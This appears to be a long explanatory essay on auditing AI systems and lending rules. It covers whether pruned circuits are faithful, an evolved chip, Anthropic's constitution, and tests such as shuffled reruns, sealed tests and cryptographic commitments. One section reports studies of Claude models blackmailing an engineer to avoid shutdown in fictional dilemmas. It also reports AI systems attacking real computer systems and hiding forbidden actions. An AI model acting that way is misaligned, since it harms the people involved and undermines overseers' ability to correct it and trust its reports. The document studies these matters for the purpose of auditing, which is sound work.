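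The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. On average, circuits from a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

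Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. The pruning ensured that they were sufficient, meaning that they could still do the task with the rest of the network frozen. They were also necessary, since removing them severely damaged the network's performance.

The best evidence comes from a task about nested lists, where the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. In a simplified version, two opening brackets in 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in 100 symbols give only 0.02, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The researchers tested the whole, unpruned network on long lists, and it made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.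 Reading the circuit had therefore revealed a fault in the network that actually runs.

This success may not be typical. The researchers interpreted only three circuits in detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They simplified the bracket circuit by hand, removing parts they judged redundant and rescaling others to compensate. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

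### Circuits that the pruning created

Training selects the network, and pruning then selects a circuit from it. Gao and colleagues ran the pruning program 256 times for every combination of model and task to tune its settings, and the results improved dramatically as they did so. Someone who sees only the 12 nodes can't tell how much of their neatness comes from the network and how much from this search.

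In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits here too, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. But Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate, while a circuit for choosing the right pronoun needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore produce a circuit for a task the network had no reason to learn.

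An auditor could expose the nonsense circuit by running the whole network, which presumably doesn't finish sentences that way. In another of Drori's experiments, which is harder to dismiss, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", whichever matched the first person named. Every sentence used for pruning named one male and one female, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the first name, or by looking at the second and choosing the opposite pronoun.

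Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs met the target. When both people were the same sex, many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, as would be expected if they used the second name. The whole network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so those circuits did the task differently from the network.

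These results are evidence against the pruning more than against sparse training. They also don't apply fully to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori froze the unused nodes at zero rather than at their averages. Drori thinks using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though these might have needed about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

Freezing nodes at their averages is still a weak test. If a node is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, a value it never takes. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, replaces the value of a supposedly irrelevant node with values it has on other inputs, and also swaps values that are supposed to mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test.

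Researchers can avoid the pruning by studying the network's weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. This is evidence about the network itself, but someone who can explain individual weights may still not understand the whole network, as with the 427 pneumonia rules.

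Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one, which makes the sparse model a surrogate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy example, that another kind of surrogate can match a network's behaviour while misrepresenting its steps.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Even a network small enough to search completely can contain many circuits that each perform its task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs and two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

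They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. In a simplified example, one neuron can have two interpretations because the gate it matches depends on the cut-off chosen between values that count as 0 and values that count as 1.

| Inputs | Neuron's value | Reading with a cut-off of 0.25 | Reading with a cut-off of 0.75 |
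|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. They changed values inside the network and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

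The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network in the main comparison had exactly one.

The disagreement is somewhat smaller than the totals make it look, because the researchers counted every sub-network that worked, and many of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two. Anyone can also calculate the network's output for all four pairs of inputs, and every explanation agrees with the result. An auditor who needs only the output can use any of the explanations, but one who claims that the network "really" computes an OR and then an AND needs more evidence.

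Drori's pronoun circuits gave the same answers on the sentences used for pruning but different answers on others, so the choice of explanation affects predictions outside the pruning set. Similarly, the income and postcode trees made the same predictions for past borrowers but different ones for new borrowers. Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't reliably help, because a shortcut may need fewer nodes than the method the network uses. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation.

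### Cells with no connection to the output

A reader can also draw wrong conclusions from a complete description of a circuit. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit on a physical chip. The chip was a grid of small cells, and software could set what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to. The settings for the 100 cells in one corner took 1,800 bits.

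*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that would give a high voltage for one of two tones and a low voltage for the other. The slower tone repeated every thousandth of a second, but each cell reacted within five billionths of a second, and the circuit had no clock. The search began with 50 random settings, scored each on the chip, and bred new ones from the best. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked perfectly.

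Thompson traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires could affect it through those paths. He then used a program to hold cells at constant values and check whether the circuit still worked. It needed 32 cells to be left free to vary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely impaired the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

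The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but made occasional errors outside that range. When Thompson loaded the same 1,800 bits into another part of the chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Someone who read the bits would have known every setting, but not the physical properties of the silicon that the circuit relied on.

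Engineers normally prevent this by restricting how the parts of a chip can interact, often with a clock that keeps them in step. Those restrictions let people treat a chip as pure logic and ignore its physics. Thompson deliberately left them out, and the search rewarded any arrangement that worked.

The comparison with neural networks is limited because a network's calculation is arithmetic, so every influence passes through a weight that an auditor could in principle look up. But a diagram of the weights can mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting a function that doesn't exist. Researchers at Anthropic point out that a large weight may seem to join two components that never interact on the data.

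### A constitution and the model trained on it

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a written specification. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say it describes in detail the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and that it "directly shapes" that behaviour. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) say that it is about 20,000 words long and that Anthropic uses it in training, both with example responses and with rewards.

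Unlike the two-year rule, the constitution includes reasons. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. It should do so because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. As with a lender's records, this is only the writers' own account of why they chose this priority.

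The reasons in the specification explain what Anthropic wanted, not what training produced. Different sets of values could produce the same good responses in training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour if they were earlier trained on documents about different specifications. This is good evidence that a specification can affect a model, but it also means that someone who sees only the fine-tuning examples can't tell which values the model learned.

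### Which training carried over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined how different kinds of training affected older Claude models. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three such tests. The table shows the rates after further training and the amount of text in tokens (words or parts of words).

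| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 per cent |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15 per cent |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3 per cent |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1 per cent |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1 per cent |

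In all the examples of similar dilemmas, the AI refused to act unethically. The reasoning in its responses was mainly what reduced the rate from 15 to 3 per cent. The constitution also made a difference. When preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the model trained on the advice misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but they did not behave equally well elsewhere. In a separate automated audit of other situations, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had also trained on dilemmas similar to the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

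Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards. These results are encouraging, but a model that blackmails someone in 19 per cent of tests is still far from what the constitution describes.

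A model can also describe the text accurately without behaving as it prescribes. After this training, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who asked a model to explain its constitution could therefore get an accurate answer that was a poor guide to its behaviour.

Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's view of alignment training is compatible with the May results, which showed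 that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. The May experiments used older models and a limited set of tests, so Lindsey's broader judgement is a reason not to assume that the best methods will work everywhere.

### When reading the text is reading the system

Even the two-year rule can differ from the system that applies it. Suppose the bank's software rounds the time at an address to the nearest year before it checks the rule. An applicant with 19 months counts as having two years and gets the loan, although they don't qualify under the written rule. An auditor could discover this by entering test applications with 17, 19, 23 and 25 months into the bank's system. If the results match the rule on both sides of the cut-off, and the installed code contains no other steps, the auditor can treat the written rule as the one the system runs.

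For a circuit, the auditor also needs evidence that the omitted parts don't matter. They should vary those parts together, because small effects can add up. In Thompson's experiment, holding certain cells constant one at a time made no detectable difference, but holding them all constant at once did. A commenter on Drori's post recommends removing random or deliberately awkward combinations of parts, since a pruning program can otherwise choose parts whose effects cancel out.

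The circuit should also match the whole network on inputs unlike those used to find it. A few sentences about two women would have shown that many of Drori's pronoun circuits fail this test. The long lists were a good test of the bracket circuit because the circuit predicted a mistake that nobody would otherwise have expected. Even when a circuit passes, the auditor has evidence about only one task, and the rest of the network may do anything on others.

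A constitution can't pass this kind of test, because nobody can work out a model's exact response from 20,000 words of principles. An auditor has to treat its statements as claims about the model and test them separately. The claim "The model does not undermine human oversight" has to be tested in situations unlike the training examples, since a model can score well on familiar dilemmas and behave badly elsewhere. The constitution helps the auditor decide what to test and what counts as a failure, but evidence that the model follows it has to come from examining the model.

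## How to test the selection without opening the search

An auditor who has confirmed that the bank runs the two-year rule as written still doesn't know why the bank chose it. The search that produced the rule may be secret or too large to follow. The auditor may still be able to rerun the search without understanding it, test the rule on data the bank has never seen, or ask for records that would have been hard for the bank to alter later.

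### Running the search again

The auditor reruns the search with one thing changed and checks whether it produces the same rule. The auditor decides what to change based on the suspected bad reason for the original choice.

To test for luck, the auditor can shuffle the outcomes, reassigning the repayments and defaults at random among the same borrowers. No rule then has a real connection with default, so the winner's score must be luck. Suppose the auditor shuffles the outcomes 99 times, reruns the million-rule search each time, and finds that the winning groups of 400 contain between 68 and 78 defaulters. The bank's winner, with 70, is then within the range that luck produces. A winner with 110 would beat all 99 shuffled ones, which would happen at most one time in 100 if the records contained no real pattern.

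With shuffling, nobody has to work out how much the candidate rules overlap, because they overlap in the same way in every rerun. But the auditor has to rerun the whole search. If the analysts tried 20 versions of the program and the auditor reruns only the last, the test leaves out 19 other chances to get lucky. A rule can also pass the test because of a pattern that is real in the records but won't last. The asthma rule probably would have passed for this reason.

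To test for recall, the auditor can replace names such as "length of residence" with labels such as x₇. A purely numerical search should return the same rule. If it doesn't, some part of the program uses the names, perhaps to break ties alphabetically. A language model may behave very differently without the names, as one did when it had to find equations for anonymous variables. Its answers also vary from run to run, so the auditor should compare many runs with and without the names. If the model proposes the residence rule in 15 of 20 runs with names and 2 of 20 without, the names affected its choice.

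That result doesn't prove recall, since names can also help a model reason. The opposite result can mislead too, because a model may recognise a column from its values. A column of whole numbers from 18 to 90 is probably age, whatever its label.

Removing a feature shows whether the bank had an alternative. Suppose the best rule makes 120 mistakes per 1,000 borrowers, and the best rule without residence makes 121. The bank then had almost no reason in its records to prefer residence. This test takes less computation than listing the whole Rashomon set, but it finds only one alternative. The test can mislead if another column carries the same information. For example, a rule based on the date of an applicant's last move is the old rule in another form.

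Finally, the auditor can change the random seed, the number from which a program computes all its random choices. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that anyone with the seed can replay a run exactly. They also warn that a decision-maker could generate many sets of random values and keep whichever gives the preferred result. Suppose a program returns the residence rule for only one seed in 50. A manager who tried 200 seeds would have a 98 per cent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If the auditor runs 100 new seeds and the rule appears about twice, the bank should explain how it came to use such an unusual seed.

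All these tests need the program and the data. A vendor may refuse to provide them, or may hand over a tidier program than the one it used. The language model that proposed the rule may no longer be available.

Kroll and colleagues also question how much anyone can learn by changing a system's inputs and watching its outputs. They cite a study of online advertising in which changing a user's stated gender changed the advertisements they saw for high-paying jobs. The researchers showed that stated gender caused the difference, but could not identify the mechanism or say whether the result would hold elsewhere. Rerunning a search has the same weakness, because an auditor may find that the names mattered without learning how.

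### Sealed tests

A sealed test needs less cooperation from the bank. A third party holds records that the bank has never seen. The bank finalizes its rule and hands it over, and the third party runs it once on those records and reports the score. Luck in the search can't inflate the score, because the search didn't use the sealed records. The score also shows whether a rule that a language model reproduced from its training data works for these borrowers.

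The model must be fixed before its developer sees the audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that use cryptography to certify a model while keeping it private. It shows that a dishonest developer who knew the audit data in advance could get a model certified as over 99 per cent accurate when it was less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, but it certified the model's accuracy only on the audit data.

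Their remedy is to test on data independent of both the model and its training data. They conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public test set, or reuses one that the developer has learned much about. But companies that audit a supplier's model typically show the supplier the test data, and nothing requires the supplier to finish the model first.

Reusing the sealed records weakens the test even if the third party never shows them to anyone, because every reported result gives the bank some information about them. Suppose the bank gets ten pass-or-fail answers, revising its rule after each, before it submits a final version. Ten answers can come out in 1,024 ways, so the bank could end up with any of 1,024 rules. With 1,000 sealed cases, allowing for all of them raises the 95 per cent limit on the gap between the measured and true error rates from 0.043 to about 0.073.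 After 100 answers, the limit would be about 0.19. An auditor should therefore ask how many times the bank has taken the test, and use new records when the number gets large.

A sealed test, like other tests on fresh data, can't show why the bank preferred this rule to an equally accurate one. Its score may also be a poor guide to the rule's future accuracy if conditions change.

### Records of the search

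An auditor usually needs records to learn about the options the bank rejected. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document their goals and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how the model is used, partly because these records can show whether the developers were careful.

Engineers use the word "provenance" for a record of where data and models came from. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a record could contain. For data, this includes the source, the reasons for including or excluding cases, and each cleaning step, with the person responsible and the date. For models, it includes the settings, code, logs and comparisons between designs.

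To make "the model must be interpretable" something an engineer can check, researchers replaced it with specific requirements, such as saving the training data, the cleaning steps and the final formula. They tried this on a simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Working in Excel from the saved records, they removed the empty entries, rescaled the input, calculated the line, and got the same formula as the original code.

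This shows that good records can let an outsider rebuild a model. But it was an easy case, because ordinary linear regression has one best line for a given set of data, and nobody had to choose among a million candidates. In a second experiment, with a classifier, the records were not enough to rebuild the model, though they helped to map how its predictions changed with its inputs. The software also had no proper place for cleaning steps, so these had to be stored as if they were model parameters. An auditor would want those steps clearly labelled, since dropping certain borrowers from the data can determine which rule is selected.

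Vonderhaar and colleagues go too far in treating saved records as proof that a model is interpretable. A decision tree with 10,000 leaves could have perfect records and still be too large for anyone to understand. The records are more useful for finding out how the tree came about.

The most useful record in the lender's case would list every rule the program scored, in order, with its result. An auditor could use it to count the candidates and see whether a rule about time in a job had tied with the residence rule. But the lender can leave embarrassing runs out of the log. The auditor can catch some omissions by rerunning the search or by comparing the log with the bills for computing time.

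### Announcing the procedure first

A bank could also write its records after someone complains. Kroll and colleagues describe how a cryptographic commitment can prevent this. The bank runs a file through a standard calculation and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can work out the file from the code. If the bank later reveals the file and a matching key, anyone can check that they fit the code, and the bank can't feasibly produce a different file that also fits.

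Kroll and colleagues use commitments to establish procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case. A bank could commit to its lending rule in January and show in December that it had used the same rule all year. If the bank refused to open the commitment, a court could assume the worst about its contents.

A zero-knowledge proof can provide some of this assurance, because it convinces other people that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In one of Kroll and colleagues' examples, a sales contractor proves that she has paid enough tax without disclosing her prices or earnings. A lender could commit separately to its rule, an applicant's details and the decision, then prove that applying the rule to those details gives that decision. The applicant would know that nobody had made an exception for them, and the rule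 would stay secret.

The same method can cover the choice of the rule. The bank commits to its search program and its records, and takes the random seed from a source it doesn't control, such as a public dice roll. It then proves that this program, with these records and this seed, returned the residence rule. This rules out the bank trying 200 seeds, or the manager swapping the winner for a rule that looks better in a letter.

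But a bank that already has the records can run 50 programs in private and commit only to the one that returns the rule it wants. To prevent this, the bank has to commit to one program before the records exist, for example before this year's borrowers have had time to repay or default.

Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee that a procedure is good policy. Suppose the bank announces that it will score a million rules on 1,000 past loans and keep the best, then proves that it did so. Even though the proof is valid, the chosen rule may have scored best on those loans by luck.

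### Proofs of training

Some researchers have built proofs of this kind for machine learning. Evidence about training is useful partly because, according to theoretical work, some tampering with training cannot feasibly be detected by inspecting the finished model.

Confidential-PROFITT, a 2023 system by Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, certifies that decision trees were trained fairly. Its learning procedure limits how much each question in the tree can reveal about a protected characteristic such as sex. The company training the tree then proves to an auditor that it followed the procedure, without showing them the tree or the training data.

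The auditor learns that the procedure ran on the data the company supplied, but not that the data were representative. Luck and colleagues list Confidential-PROFITT among the schemes that a dishonest developer could exploit. They examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the papers proposed using public test data. They stress that the problem is how far people can rely on the certificates, and that the cryptography is not broken.

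Proofs also take computing time on top of training. Researchers who built a system for proving how a model was trained described it, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, as only a first step. They still had to reduce its overhead and extend it beyond logistic regression.

Proofs about finished models have reached a larger scale. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) reports a proof of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters, generated in 343 seconds. The proof establishes a property of the model, but not how it was trained. An auditor who can read the two-year rule can already see its properties better than FairZK would show them.

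Luck and colleagues' own protocol is more useful here. The developer commits to the model before the test, and the auditor uses independent data. They prove that a model that passes will have the certified property on new cases of the same kind, up to a small error. They add that if the model is public, the auditor can skip the steps that keep it secret, which reduces the work of checking. For a readable rule that the bank is willing to show, the protocol is close to an ordinary sealed test with a published commitment.

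### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act will require some lenders to keep records like these. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes as high-risk, for example, a system that scores people's creditworthiness from their income and payment behaviour to support lending decisions. The Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system is put into service and to keep that documentation up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

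The duty does not apply yet, because amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation of much of what Selbst and Barocas ask for, including the system's intended purpose, what it is designed to optimise, and the key design choices with the reasons for them. The provider must also describe how it obtained and selected the data, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The text doesn't expressly require a list of rejected candidate models. A regulator could argue that the "methods and steps" of development include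 the number of rules a program tried, but a bank might leave that number out. The documents are meant for the authorities and official assessors, so a refused applicant may never see them.

Whether the Act covers the two-year rule may depend on where the rule came from. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems based on rules that people alone defined. If the bank's analysts wrote the rule, it would probably fall outside the Act. If a program derived the same rule from loan records, the Act might cover it, although the guidelines also exclude some very simple prediction systems. A regulator could therefore need to know the rule's history to decide whether the bank had to document that history. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

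Two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly issued guidance on model risk in April 2011. A third, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017. All three replaced it on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

Parts of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) would help an auditor. It says that checking a model's soundness involves assessing and documenting the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data. It recommends that independent experts challenge these choices, and that a bank buying a model learn about its design and development data, even if the vendor withholds the code.

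But the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which includes the language model that may have proposed the two-year rule. It also doesn't cover fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A bank could argue that the two-year rule is one of these, especially if nobody checked it against records. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so the guidance may change again.

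### Testing the four histories

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of the four histories is true of the two-year rule. The rule may have had sound support, come first in a large search by luck, come from a language model because it resembled text in the training data, or been chosen by a manager from several equally accurate rules.

| Evidence | History it can exclude | What the auditor needs to find |
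|---|---|---|
| Rerun with shuffled outcomes | Lucky search | The real winner scores far above the shuffled ones |
| Rerun without names | Familiar proposal | The same rule returns, and the model can't recognise the columns |
| Rerun without residence | Manager's choice | Every other rule is clearly less accurate |
| Sealed test, passed | Lucky search | The group defaults much more often than other borrowers |
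| Sealed test, failed | Sound support | The group defaults at the usual rate, and applicants haven't changed |
| Proof that an announced search ran | Manager's choice | The bank fixed the program, including how it breaks ties, before the records existed |

The table doesn't include rerunning the search with a new random seed because that wouldn't exclude any of these histories. If a program scores the same million rules on the same records, it picks the same lucky rule whatever the seed.

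Shuffling can also test why a language model proposed a rule. If the model still proposes the residence rule after the auditor has shuffled the outcomes, the repayment records can't have been the reason. That would be strong evidence that the model proposed the rule because it was familiar, although the bank could still have checked the rule against its records afterwards.

For the sealed test, the third party needs to know whether people the rule would refuse go on to repay. Suppose it has records of 400 such borrowers, from a period when the bank lent to everyone. At the usual default rate of 10 per cent, the chance of 60 or more defaults would be roughly one in 1,000, so 70 defaults would practically rule out the possibility that the search found the rule by luck. The rule could still be a familiar proposal that happened to be true. Its origin would then matter little for predicting who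 will default, though the auditor may still doubt the bank's other rules if the bank adopts them without checking.

The manager's choice is the hardest to rule out. Even if a rerun finds an equally accurate rule about time in a job, it's possible that nobody at the bank noticed it. Records from the time could settle this if they mention both rules. If they don't, the auditor has to question the people involved. The auditor can then check their answers against anything the bank committed to before the complaint.
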